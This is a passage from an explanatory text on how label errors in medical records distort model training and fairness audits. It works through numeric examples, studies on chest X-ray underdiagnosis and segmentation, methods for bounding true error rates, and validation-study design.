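More data can compensate for random errors that are equally common in every kind of patient. Suppose a developer wants to distinguish patients with a true risk of 20% from those with a true risk of 10%, and the label records 75% of cases. The recorded rates are then 15% and 7.5%. The difference is smaller, so it is harder to detect, but about 40% more patients would make up for this. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) shows that a model trained to rank cases under this kind of noise approaches the correct ranking as the data grow. The scores remain too low, so the developer still needs some correct labels to choose a threshold.

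With label bias, a model's ranking of patients can converge on the wrong order as the dataset grows. Suppose a patient in group A has a true risk of 15% and an ideal score of 13.5%, while a patient in group B has a true risk of 20% and an ideal score of 12%. A model trained on a small dataset might rank them correctly by chance, but a model that can separate the groups and is trained on a very large dataset will reliably rank the patient in group A higher.

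More records of the same kind cannot reveal label errors. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) explains that a missing label can mean either a low risk of illness or a low chance of being labeled.

Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, show that with extra assumptions, researchers can estimate how much more common a disease is in one group than in another, but not how common it is in either. Suppose that patients with the same symptoms have the same risk in both groups, that there are no false positives, and that all ill patients within a group are equally likely to be diagnosed. If 45% of patients with the same symptoms are recorded as ill in group A and 30% in group B, the label must be 1.5 times as sensitive in group A. But the true risk could be 50%, with label sensitivities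 of 90% and 60%, or 60%, with sensitivities of 75% and 50%.

### Artificial errors and real ones

In most of these experiments, researchers changed the labels on purpose, because they need to know the right answer to measure the harm. Real errors are rarely as random as these changes. A radiologist is more likely to miss a faint tumour than an obvious one, and a doctor is more likely to overlook an illness with unusual symptoms.

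The pattern of label errors can change the result considerably, even if the number of errors stays the same. Suppose group B has 200 ill patients, all with inputs that indicate a true risk of 70%, and the label misses 80 of them. If the misses are random, the ideal score is 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% for every patient, and a 40% threshold still catches them all. But if the label misses exactly the 80 patients with faint tumours, and the model can recognise a faint tumour, it learns to score those patients at zero and the other 120 at 70%. The hospital then misses 80 ill patients. This can happen without the model identifying the group, and group B will suffer more if faint tumours are more common there.

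Errors concentrated in difficult cases can also be less harmful than random ones. Menon and colleagues describe conditions under which a label that is least reliable for borderline patients still ranks patients correctly. Whether real errors are more or less harmful than artificial ones therefore depends on which patients the label misses, which is usually unknown.

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) used seven collections of medical images to test how ten methods designed to cope with wrong labels handled artificial and real errors. Some of the artificial errors were random, and others were more likely in images that resembled another disease. Three of the collections, two of retinal photographs and one of chest X-rays, contained real errors from clinical labeling. The methods did substantially worse when errors were real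 or very common. These results are a reason to distrust success on artificial errors, but they do not show how real errors affect fairness, because the study did not compare groups of patients.

The mechanism also operates outside simulations. The commercial algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined learned its bias from real cost records, without race as an input. The exact figures from the experiments transfer much less well to other settings. The drop from 0.898 to 0.518 occurred with one error rate, one threshold rule and a group that had 89% of the images.

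The experiments also treat the original labels as correct, but one of the chest X-ray collections that Jones and colleagues used, MIMIC-CXR, has "No Finding" labels that are often wrong. The models trained on supposedly clean labels had probably already learned some of these errors, and their predictions would have been scored as correct wherever the test labels had the same errors.

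## How wrong labels distort fairness audits

Auditors usually take their test patients from the same database as the training patients, so the test labels contain the same kinds of error. In the running example, the labels record 180 of the 200 ill patients in group A and 120 of the 200 in group B. Suppose the model finds 80% of the recorded cases in each group and none of the unrecorded ones.

| | Recorded cases found | Unrecorded cases found | Sensitivity in the audit | True sensitivity |
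|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 144 of 180 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 72% |
| Group B | 96 of 120 | 0 of 80 | 80% | 48% |

The auditor reports equal sensitivity for the two groups, but the model misses 56 ill patients in group A and 104 in group B. The auditor calculates sensitivity using only patients whom the records list as ill, which leaves out the 80 unrecorded cases in group B.

This false parity arises when the model and the labels are wrong about the same patients. For example, a model may learn to miss the faint tumours that radiologists overlook. Because the test labels also omit these tumours, the audit counts each miss as a correct prediction.

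### When measured sensitivity is right

Labels can also go missing for reasons unrelated to how hard a patient is to recognise. Suppose the clerks who code diagnoses skip some charts at random, and skip more at the hospital that treats group B. The model should then find 80% of the unrecorded cases too, which is 16 of 20 in group A and 64 of 80 in group B. True sensitivity is 160 of 200, or 80%, in both groups, as the audit reports.

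The other fairness measures can still be badly wrong. Suppose the model also flags 100 patients recorded as healthy in each group. If the clerks skipped charts at random, 16 of those 100 patients in group A and 64 in group B are actually ill.

| | Audit, group A | Truth, group A | Audit, group B | Truth, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 12.2% | 10.5% | 11.4% | 4.5% |
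| Positive predictive value | 59% | 66% | 49% | 82% |

The audit shows nearly equal false positive rates, although the true rate in group A is more than twice that in group B. It also suggests that flagged patients are less likely to be ill in group B than in group A, when they are actually more likely to be. A hospital that responded by raising the threshold for group B would withhold care from a group in which four out of five flagged patients are ill.

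### Gaps that do not exist

Random label errors can make a fair model look unfair. Suppose a model gives the right answer for 90% of patients at every age, but 5% of young patients and 20% of old patients have wrong labels, at random. Where a label is wrong, the auditor counts the model's right answers as mistakes and its mistakes as right answers. Measured accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86% for young patients and 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 74% for old patients, a gap of 12 points that comes entirely from the label errors.

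Petersen and colleagues distinguish random label errors from systematic ones. If the labels are wrong at random, the model may perform better than its test results suggest. If they are systematically wrong, the model learns the errors, and a test set with the same errors cannot reveal this. Petersen and colleagues conclude that equal test results across groups are neither necessary nor sufficient for equal performance.

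They therefore advise developers to find out whether a gap is real before trying to close it. Closing a gap can make a model worse. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* found that pushing models towards equal error rates lowered performance in every group. If the original gap came from the labels, patients would have received worse predictions without any benefit.

### Bounds on the true error rates

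An auditor who knows roughly how many cases the labels missed, but not which ones, can calculate bounds on how far the audit's results could be from the truth. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) developed this method for criminal justice in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. Courts use risk scores to predict who will commit another crime, but developers train and test the scores on arrests. A person who reoffends without being caught is like an ill patient without a diagnosis, and police may catch reoffenders from some groups more often than others.

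For one group of patients, write:

- a for recorded cases that the model flags, and b for recorded cases that it doesn't
- c for patients recorded as healthy whom the model flags, and d for those whom it doesn't
- m for the number of ill patients recorded as healthy

The extremes occur when the model flagged all m missed cases or none of them. If no healthy patient has a positive label, and m is no larger than c or d, then:

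- true sensitivity lies between a / (a + b + m) and (a + m) / (a + b + m)
- the true false positive rate lies between (c − m) / (c + d − m) and c / (c + d − m)
- the true positive predictive value lies between a / (a + c) and (a + m) / (a + c)

In the running example, m is 20 in group A and 80 in group B, and c is 100 in both.

| | Audit, group A | Possible truth, group A | Audit, group B | Possible truth, group B |
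|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 72% to 82% | 80% | 48% to 88% |
| False positive rate | 12.2% | 10.0% to 12.5% | 11.4% | 2.5% to 12.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 59% | 59% to 67% | 49% | 49% to 90% |

The model could be 34 points less sensitive in group B than in group A, or 16 points more sensitive, so the auditor still can't tell which group it works worse for, despite knowing exactly how many cases are missing.

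The auditor can still be sure that the model treats the groups differently in some way. It flags 244 patients in group A and 196 in group B, although each group has 200 ill and 800 healthy patients. If sensitivity and the false positive rate were both equal across the groups, the model would flag the same number in each. Fogliato and colleagues found that a similar equality was impossible in real data on COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending.

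Their results also show which way an audit is likely to be wrong. In group B, the measured sensitivity of 80% is too high if the model flags less than 80% of the missed cases, and the measured false positive rate of 11.4% is too high if it flags more than 11.4% of them. Many real models probably fall between these two values, where the audit overstates both sensitivity and the false positive rate.

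Fogliato and colleagues think a model is unlikely to find unrecorded cases more easily than recorded ones. This is less certain in medicine. Missed patients often have mild or unusual disease, but some have clear signs and were never tested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer, for example, found that doctors had left some high-risk patients untested for heart attacks. A model might recognise many of the patients with clear signs.

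The auditor usually doesn't know m and has to ask how large it would need to be to change the conclusion. If group A's labels were complete, eight missed cases in group B could open a gap of 5 points, because true sensitivity there could be as low as 96 / 128, or 75%. To report parity to within 5 points, the auditor therefore has to argue that fewer than eight of the 880 patients recorded as healthy are ill.

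The method gave wide ranges when applied to COMPAS. The measured AUC was about 0.69 for both Black and white defendants. If 5% of white defendants had reoffended unnoticed, the true AUC for that group could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. If 12% had, it could be anywhere from 0.51 (hardly better than guessing) to 0.84. COMPAS also passed a standard test of calibration by race, but it would have failed if 20 people at a single score level had reoffended unnoticed.

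Small label errors can also account for an apparent bias. In sentencing data from Pennsylvania, the same risk score corresponded to different rearrest rates for white and Black offenders. If 1,001 white reoffenders, or 6.9% of the true total, had escaped arrest, counting them would have made the difference statistically insignificant. For comparison, German billing codes missed about two thirds of patients with severe sepsis.

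Fogliato and colleagues concede that their ranges are probably too wide. The true value would fall at either end only if the model had flagged all the missed cases or none of them, but these people are likely to be spread across the range of scores. The researchers also assume there are no false positive labels, which they call implausible and adopt mainly to simplify the mathematics.

### Narrower bounds from causal assumptions

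*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of calculation into a general tool. The auditor draws a causal graph of how the labels arise and states the largest share of labels that could be wrong. Software then searches for the largest and smallest values a fairness measure could take in any causal model that fits both the graph and the data. The tool needs only each person's group, recorded label and model decision, so an outside auditor could use it without seeing the model's inputs.

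The tool reproduced Fogliato and colleagues' bounds for COMPAS at every point tested. The researchers then assumed that label errors depended only on the true outcome and the group, not directly on people's other characteristics. Under this assumption, the range for the false negative rate narrowed to a single value. The ranges for the false positive rate and positive predictive value also narrowed, but not to single values.

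This corresponds to the clerks who skip charts at random. If the auditor is sure that they do, and otherwise knows only that they missed at most 80 cases in group B, the model's true sensitivity in that group is exactly 80%, its false positive rate is between 4.5% and 11.4%, and its positive predictive value is between 49% and 82%. But the 80% figure is wrong if the clerks actually skip the milder cases and the model misses those too. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions give a false sense of security, and recommend starting the analysis with as few assumptions as possible before adding more.

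They also tested fairness measures on 14 common benchmark datasets from fields such as lending, criminal justice and employment. On each one, they trained models to satisfy a fairness measure, then calculated how unfair the models could be if some labels were wrong. Even small amounts of error could make the original result meaningless. Comparisons of positive predictive value were the most sensitive to these errors.

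Comparing the share of people flagged in each group was the most robust measure, since it does not depend much on the outcome labels. In the running example, the model flags 24.4% of group A and 19.6% of group B whether or not the labels are correct. But the auditor needs to know how much illness each group has to judge whether that difference is fair, and wrong labels can distort that figure.

Several weaknesses in the data can add up quickly. When Fawkes and colleagues allowed up to 5% of the labels in an income dataset to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing, the possible difference in error rates between groups reached its mathematical maximum. Like the other bounds, this is the worst case that an auditor cannot rule out from the data, and it gives little indication of what is likely.

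### Breast tumours outlined by software

Bounds are unnecessary when every patient has both a flawed label and a better one. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* used public MRI scans from 1,506 patients with breast cancer. Each scan has two outlines of the tumour. Radiologists, 16 in all, drew the expert outlines, and software trained on a different dataset drew the machine-made ones.

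The researchers compared outlines using the Dice score, which is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. It is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they don't overlap. The machine-made outlines matched the experts' outlines less closely for younger patients. Patients aged 40 or under had a good outline (a score above 0.8) only 70% as often as those aged 55 or over. But age explained only about 1% of the variation in scores.

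The researchers then trained their own model on the expert outlines, using 349 patients from each of three age groups. They scored its predictions against both the expert outlines and the machine-made ones. They also trained another model on the machine-made outlines and scored it against the expert outlines.

| Outlines used in training | Outlines used for scoring | Young | Middle | Older | Largest gap |
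|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 0.730 | 0.733 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Expert | Machine-made | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Machine-made | Expert | 0.680 | 0.713 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

Scoring the model against machine-made outlines made the age gap look 40% larger than it was, whereas in the running example wrong labels hide a gap. This probably happened because the software that drew the outlines had learned from other images, so it made different errors from the model. When the software outlined a young patient's tumour badly, a correct prediction scored lower because it didn't match the outline.

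Training on machine-made outlines increased the real gap by 66%. Scores fell in all three groups, but about twice as much for young patients (0.051) as for older ones (0.025). Developers who use software to label images may therefore be worsening a disadvantage they can't see. The experiment did not test their exact situation, in which the developer both trains and scores on machine-made outlines.

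Even with expert outlines throughout, a gap of 0.040 remained. To test whether young patients had more difficult cases, the researchers gave every age group 143 easy and 206 hard cases, but the gap hardly changed (0.036). Tumours in the young group were 66% larger on average and varied more in size, and the researchers think these tumours are inherently harder to outline. Dense breast tissue, which is more common in young women, can hide a tumour's edge from radiologists, so some of the remaining gap could come from errors in the expert outlines.

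Another experiment is less convincing. To test whether the gap depended on label quality, the researchers replaced some expert outlines in the training data with machine-made ones, in one age group at a time. They report no meaningful effect, but they replaced only the outlines on which the software had already done well, so the labels barely changed. When they did this for older patients, the gap rose from 0.040 to 0.057, about as large an increase as the 40% that they treat as important elsewhere. If such a small change to the labels can change the gap that much, chance differences between training runs may also account for part of the 66%. This objection applies less to the 40%, because that figure compares two scores for identical predictions.

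### Spine scans and false confidence

*False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) describes an audit that machine-made labels distorted in a different way. It uses 1,254 neck MRI examinations from Duke University, in which a model has to outline the bones and discs of the spine. About 40% have expert outlines, which a researcher without medical training drafted and a radiologist corrected. The dataset's creators trained software on those outlines and used it to label the rest.

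No examination had both expert and machine-made outlines, so Juni and colleagues recreated the machine-made ones. They trained their main model on 318 examinations outlined by experts and 480 outlined by machine. They trained a second model on expert outlines only, and used it to outline 76 test examinations that experts had also outlined and that were not in its training data. They could then score the main model's predictions for these 76 against both the expert outlines and the second model's outlines.

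| | Scored against experts | Scored against machine-made outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Average Dice score | 0.897 | 0.973 |
| Gap between best and worst age group | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Typical spread of scores within a group | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| Significant differences between patient groups | 0 of 63 tests | 11 of 63 tests |

The average score rose by nearly 8 points because the two models had learned from overlapping data and made similar mistakes. Scoring one against the other measures how alike they are. A developer who tested a new model against this dataset's machine-made outlines would overestimate the model's accuracy for the same reason.

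All 11 significant differences concerned age. The age gap was smaller when measured against the machine-made outlines, but it became statistically significant. Juni and colleagues call this false confidence, in contrast to the false magnitude of the gap in the breast MRI study. They attribute it to the narrower spread of scores, which makes a tiny difference easier to detect.

That explanation seems incomplete. The gap shrank at least as much as the spread did, and the test uses only the ranking of the scores, which would not change if all the differences shrank equally. So the machine-made outlines must also have changed the ranking, perhaps by removing inconsistencies in the experts' outlines that had nothing to do with age.

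The change from 0 to 11 is also less dramatic than it sounds. Many of the 63 tests overlap because they measure the same age difference in slightly different ways. For the main comparison of three age groups, the reported test statistics correspond to P values of about 0.03 with expert outlines and 0.003 with machine-made ones. The expert result rose above the usual limit of 0.05 only after correction for running so many tests. Patients over 60 had the lowest scores by both standards, so the difference may well be real, but at under 3 points it is probably too small to matter to a patient.

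An auditor who reported only the significant results would have called this model biased by age. Juni and colleagues recommend also reporting the size of each gap and who or what produced the labels. Their test set was small, with about 20 Black patients, so finding no significant difference by race is weak evidence that none exists.

### The dispute over chest X-rays

Researchers have argued most directly about labels and audits in the case of chest X-rays. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections, separately and combined (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). They measured the underdiagnosis rate, which is how often a model predicted "No Finding" for a patient with a recorded disease. If a hospital used such a model to decide which X-rays a doctor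 reads first, these patients would have to wait.

In the Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, and Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. In the Stanford collection, CheXpert, the rate was also higher for women and younger patients. In ChestX-ray14, from a research hospital that selects its patients, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, but some of these subgroups were very small.

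Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the models reported disease less often in healthy members of these groups than in other healthy patients. They reasoned that if the models were simply less accurate for these groups, such false positives would be more common. They therefore took the finding as evidence that the models selectively underdiagnose underserved patients. They acknowledged that the labels came from clinical records and might already contain doctors' biases, which the models could then amplify.

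Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the experiment could not show this. One objection was that the proportion of healthy people differs between the groups. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had the label "No Finding", depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had used a single threshold for everyone, which will produce different error rates in groups like these even if every label is correct.

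Suppose, for example, that 200 young and 200 old patients have X-rays that are hard to interpret, and that 140 of the young patients but only 60 of the old ones are healthy. A model that can tell age from the image gives each young patient a 70% chance of being healthy and each old patient a 30% chance, and both figures are correct. With a threshold of 50%, it classifies all the young patients as healthy and all the old ones as ill. Its only mistakes are missing the 60 ill young patients and raising false alarms for the 60 healthy old ones, so the same inverse pattern appears even though all the labels are correct.

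The choice of measure affects an audit's result too. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also calculated how many of the patients the model classified as healthy had a recorded disease. By this measure, the model did better for women than for men and for young patients than for old ones.

Bernhardt and colleagues' other main objection was to the test labels. The original study had split each collection at random, so any mislabeling of a group was equally common in the training and test data. A model that had learned to underdiagnose the group might look fair, and a fair model might look biased because it recognized disease in images wrongly labeled as normal. The critics argued that trusting the test requires assuming its labels are correct. But then the training labels are also correct, and the model can't have learned its bias from them.

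This objection is strong, but it doesn't hold for every kind of label error. The underdiagnosis rate is calculated only among patients with a recorded disease. If doctors miss cases at random within each group, the recorded cases are a representative sample of that group's cases, and the rate is correct even though the labels are biased. In the previous section's example with a 40% threshold, a model that could tell the groups apart found 160 of the 200 ill patients in group A and 80 of 200 in group B. An auditor using the biased labels would find the same sensitivities, 144 of 180 (80%) and 48 of 120 (40%). The audit would therefore reveal the model's bias, even though the model learned it from labels with the same errors.

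Mislabeled test images also cannot explain the inverse pattern if the model is fair. A fair model would recognise disease in a group's images that were wrongly labeled healthy, and the auditor would count these as false alarms. The underserved groups would then appear to have more false alarms, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found fewer. Differences in how many people in each group are healthy explain the pattern more easily.

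The software that read the radiologists' reports could also have created a gap by recording disease in healthy patients. Suppose it does this for 5% of healthy patients at every age and records every real case. Suppose also that the model misses 20% of ill patients and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones at every age.

| Per 1,000 patients | Truly ill | Healthy but recorded as ill | Recorded as ill but declared healthy | Apparent underdiagnosis rate |
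|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 400 | 30 | 80 + 27 = 107 of 430 | 25% |
| Old | 800 | 10 | 160 + 9 = 169 of 810 | 21% |

The true rate is 20% in both groups. The apparent rate is higher in the young because more of them are healthy, which gives the software more chances to record a disease they don't have. Bernhardt and colleagues raised concerns about the software's errors, especially for the smallest subgroups, and did not claim that the models were fair.

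*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022) makes a separate criticism, which Petersen and colleagues illustrate with age and sex. Suppose a model finds 60% of cases in patients over 80 and 80% in everyone else, regardless of sex. If half of the ill women but only a fifth of the ill men are over 80, the model finds 70% of cases in women and 76% in men. It would appear to disadvantage women, although the difference is due to age.

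The original researchers answered both critiques. According to The Pathologist, they accepted several points, including the differences in how common disease was, the difficulty of training on biased data, and the problems of extracting labels with software. But they maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must deal with before hospitals use such models.

### Later evidence on the X-ray models

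Some members of the original team re-examined the question in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*. At a fixed threshold, their model again underdiagnosed Black patients more than white patients and raised fewer false alarms for them. But its AUC and calibration did not differ significantly between the two groups. The model apparently distinguished ill from healthy patients about equally well in both, as one would expect if the critics were right about the single threshold. This evidence is inconclusive because the researchers measured AUC and calibration against the same doubtful labels.

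The results for age also support the critics. The model was worst at telling ill from healthy patients in the oldest group, whereas in the original study the youngest patients had the highest underdiagnosis rate. A high underdiagnosis rate in one group therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is bad at recognising disease in that group.

Evidence about the labels themselves is limited. The same team checked 1,200 "No Finding" labels and found that accuracy differed significantly by age but not by sex or ethnicity. The check could not measure how often the software missed disease in each group. *From Detection to Mitigation* compared the readings of eight radiologists for 500 CheXpert patients and found that the radiologists did not disagree disproportionately about any group. This comparison could not detect disease that all the radiologists missed.

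Anatomy may also make labels less accurate for women. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) explains that breast tissue leaves the lungs underexposed on an X-ray. Petersen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Larrazabal and colleagues in which models trained only on women still did worse for women than for men on some conditions, such as a collapsed lung. This could mean that women's X-rays are harder to read. If so, radiologists probably also make more mistakes on them, which would make the labels worse.

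The inverse pattern has since appeared in a newer type of model that combines images with language, so it is not specific to one model. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that underdiagnosis rates in MIMIC-CXR differ by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. But testing another model on the same collection does not show whether the threshold, the patients or the labels cause the pattern.

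When a model classifies an ill patient as healthy, the patient will wait for a doctor whatever caused the error, but the remedy depends on the cause. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that developers can correct for differences in age or disease rates by reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that separate thresholds are hard to estimate for small groups and require the hospital to know which groups each patient belongs to. If radiologists or software mislabeled one group's images more often than another's, adjusting the threshold would only fit the model to the wrong labels, and someone would have to relabel the images.

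## Checking labels against better evidence

Relabeling every patient in a database usually costs too much, but checking a few hundred can be enough to estimate how often the labels are wrong in each group. Epidemiologists call this a validation study. It compares the labels of a sample of patients (the validation subset) with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing the true outcome. Many researchers skip this step. According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, only 8% of the infectious disease studies that used these databases had evaluated their case definitions.

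A validation study of labels has six steps:

1. Choose the reference standard, and decide in advance what counts as ill, healthy or impossible to tell.
2. Sort the patients by group, hospital, recorded label and the model's decision, and draw a random sample from every combination.
3. Hide the recorded label and the model's output from the reviewers, and the patient's group where possible.
4. Have at least two reviewers judge each patient independently, then adjudicate, which means settling their disagreements through discussion or a more senior opinion.
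5. Scale the results up to the whole database, and estimate the label's error rates for each group.
6. Recompute the fairness audit with the corrected figures.

Sampling from every hospital matters because their records can differ as widely as the German sepsis codes did, so a sample from one hospital chosen for convenience could give a very misleading result.

### What the reviewers find

In the running example, the records list 180 patients in group A and 120 in group B as ill. Suppose reviewers with a perfect reference standard check a quarter of the patients in each combination of group and recorded label, 500 in all. They confirm all the recorded cases they check, 45 in group A and 30 in group B. The table shows the expected findings among the patients recorded as healthy.

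| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as healthy | 820 | 880 |
| Reviewed | 205 | 220 |
| Truly ill among those reviewed | 5 | 20 |
| Estimated missed cases in the database | 20 | 80 |
| 95% confidence interval | 9 to 46 | 52 to 120 |
| Estimated label sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| 95% confidence interval | 80% to 95% | 50% to 70% |

The intervals are calculated by Wilson's method and assume that every recorded case is truly ill. They are wide, but those for label sensitivity do not overlap, so the developer can be fairly sure that the label is less sensitive in group B. A smaller study could easily fail to show this difference. If the reviewers checked 50 patients recorded as healthy from each group, they would expect to find one missed case in group A and four or five in group B, and chance alone could produce that gap.

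At 30 minutes per chart, reviewing 500 charts takes one person about 250 hours, mostly spent on patients who turn out to be healthy. Checking only the recorded cases would take less time, but in this example the reviewers would confirm every one of them, report that the labels were perfect in both groups, and find none of the 100 missed cases.

### Scaling up the sample

A team that checks both labeled and unlabeled records can still misjudge label sensitivity if it ignores that the sample has a different mix of patients from the database. Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024), in *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, give an example with 1,100 patients, 100 of whom software has labeled as ill. Reviewers check 50 patients with the label, of whom 49 are ill, and 50 without it, of whom 3 are ill. In this sample, label sensitivity is 49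 of 52, or 94%. But each labeled patient in the sample represents 2 in the database, and each unlabeled patient represents 20. The database therefore contains about 98 ill patients with the label and 60 without it, so label sensitivity is 98 of 158, or 62%.

Bhasin and colleagues give the corrected figure a 95% interval of 55% to 68%, which looks much too narrow for an estimate that depends on three missed cases. They calculate that between 2% and 16% of the unlabeled patients could be ill, which would put label sensitivity between about 38% and 82%.

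Forgetting to scale up hides most of the label bias in a fairness check. Suppose the reviewers in the running example checked 100 recorded cases and 100 patients recorded as healthy in each group. Without scaling, they would report a label sensitivity of 98% in group A and 92% in group B, a gap of 6 points instead of 30. *Common misconceptions about validation studies* (2020) makes the general point that how researchers draw the sample determines which error rates they can validly estimate, and that whether they sample each group separately also matters.

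### Recomputing the audit

In the previous section's audit, the model flagged 80% of the recorded cases and 100 patients recorded as healthy in each group. To correct the audit, the developer needs to know how many of the missed cases the model flagged, so the sample has to include both flagged and unflagged patients. Sampling a quarter of the patients recorded as healthy gives 25 flagged and 180 unflagged patients in group A, and 25 flagged and 195 unflagged in group B. The table shows two possible results.

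| Missed cases found among | A, flagged | A, not flagged | B, flagged | B, not flagged | True model sensitivity in A | True model sensitivity in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model overlooks the same patients as the label | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 72% | 48% |
| Clerks skipped charts at random | 4 | 1 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 80% |

Both reviews found 5 missed cases in group A and 20 in group B, but the model is unfair to group B in the first row and equally sensitive for both groups in the second. Allowing for chance, the model's sensitivity in the first row is roughly 64% to 78% in group A and 40% to 58% in group B, so the gap is probably real. The bounds analysis described earlier, which used only the number of missed cases, could not show which group the model served worse.

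Some teams save effort by reviewing only the patients on whom the label and the model disagree. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with the people who grade eye photographs for a national screening programme. When the algorithm and the grader agreed on the severity of an image that specialists had not adjudicated, their grade became the reference standard, even if both were wrong. In the first row of the table, every missed case is a patient whom both the label and the model classify as healthy. A review limited to disagreements would find none of these patients and would confirm the false figure of 80%.

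### Choosing which charts to review

Reviewing the same share of every group is simple but inefficient. For a fixed number of reviews, the most precise estimate comes from sampling each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its errors. If the error rates among patients recorded as healthy are 2.4% in group A and 9.1% in group B, the team should assign about 142 of the 425 reviews to group A and 283 to group B.

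The team does not know these rates at the start, so it has to learn them as it goes. One design in *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification* does this in two waves. The researchers first pick half the sample by taking equal numbers from each combination of recorded outcome and exposure, then choose the other half.

In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) describe a method that updates the review plan after every review. It predicts which records are likely to be wrong and has experts check more often those whose correction would most change the final result. It also spreads some reviews across all the records and weights each result according to the chance of selecting that record, so that focusing on suspicious records does not distort the estimate.

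Lin and colleagues also use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stay valid whenever the team stops reviewing labels. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the team fixed the sample size in advance. A team that keeps looking at the results and stops when they seem convincing will be wrong more than 5% of the time. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, the new method needed a median of 603 expert reviews to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method with the same guarantee.

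Lin and colleagues did not test the method on medical data, where it may not reduce the number of reviews as much. In Kenya, the errors clustered at particular camera stations, which made them easier to predict. Comparing groups also takes more reviews than making an estimate for a whole database, because each group needs enough reviews of its own.

### Correcting a recorded rate

A developer who cannot review charts may know the label's error rates from an earlier study. The formula for recorded rates given earlier can then be solved for the true rate. The result is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

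true rate = (recorded rate + label specificity − 1) / (label sensitivity + label specificity − 1)

In the running example, label specificity is 100%, so the true rate is 0.18 / 0.90 = 20% in group A and 0.12 / 0.60 = 20% in group B. The correction needs to use each group's own error rates. If the developer used the average sensitivity of 75% for both, the estimates would be 24% and 16%, and the false gap would grow from 6 points in the records to 8.

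The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because its denominator is zero. In that case, healthy patients are as likely as ill ones to have the label, so it contains no information about the disease. When the sum is close to 1, small errors in either figure can change the answer enormously.

The estimated true rate can also be impossible. Suppose the developer borrowed a specificity of 85% for group B. The label would then mark 15% of patients as ill even if nobody had the disease, but the records show only 12%, so the estimate would be negative. The developer would at least know that the borrowed figures do not fit these patients.

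A corrected estimate can be plausible but still very uncertain. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, use the example of an East African survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In an earlier validation study, a test of this type had correctly identified 208 of 221 infected people and 31 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates gives an estimated prevalence of 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from below zero to nearly 10%.

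Most of that uncertainty comes from the 32 uninfected people. If the test had classified all of them correctly, the estimate would have been 5.7%. If it had misclassified two instead of one, the estimate would have been negative. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's confidence interval performs poorly, and that several alternatives treat the error rates as known, which leaves this uncertainty out.

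The formula also corrects only the rate for a whole group. It does not identify the missed patients, so a developer cannot use it alone to find out whether the model flags them.

### Panels of experts

Every check so far assumed a perfect reference standard, but no real standard is perfect. An expert panel is often the easiest standard to arrange, and the grading of eye photographs is a well-measured example of what a panel can add. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade 1,958 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. The specialists first worked alone, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

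Each specialist working alone had found only 74% to 82% of the cases which that consensus graded as moderate or worse. A majority vote of the three would have found 88%, so the other 12% were found only through discussion. The specialists had often mistaken dust or marks on the lens for disease, or disagreed about the boundaries between grades.

The better labels also made it easier to see whether a model had improved. Giving the model sharper images raised its AUC for mild or worse disease from 95.2% to 98.4% when measured against the consensus, but made hardly any difference when measured against the majority vote.

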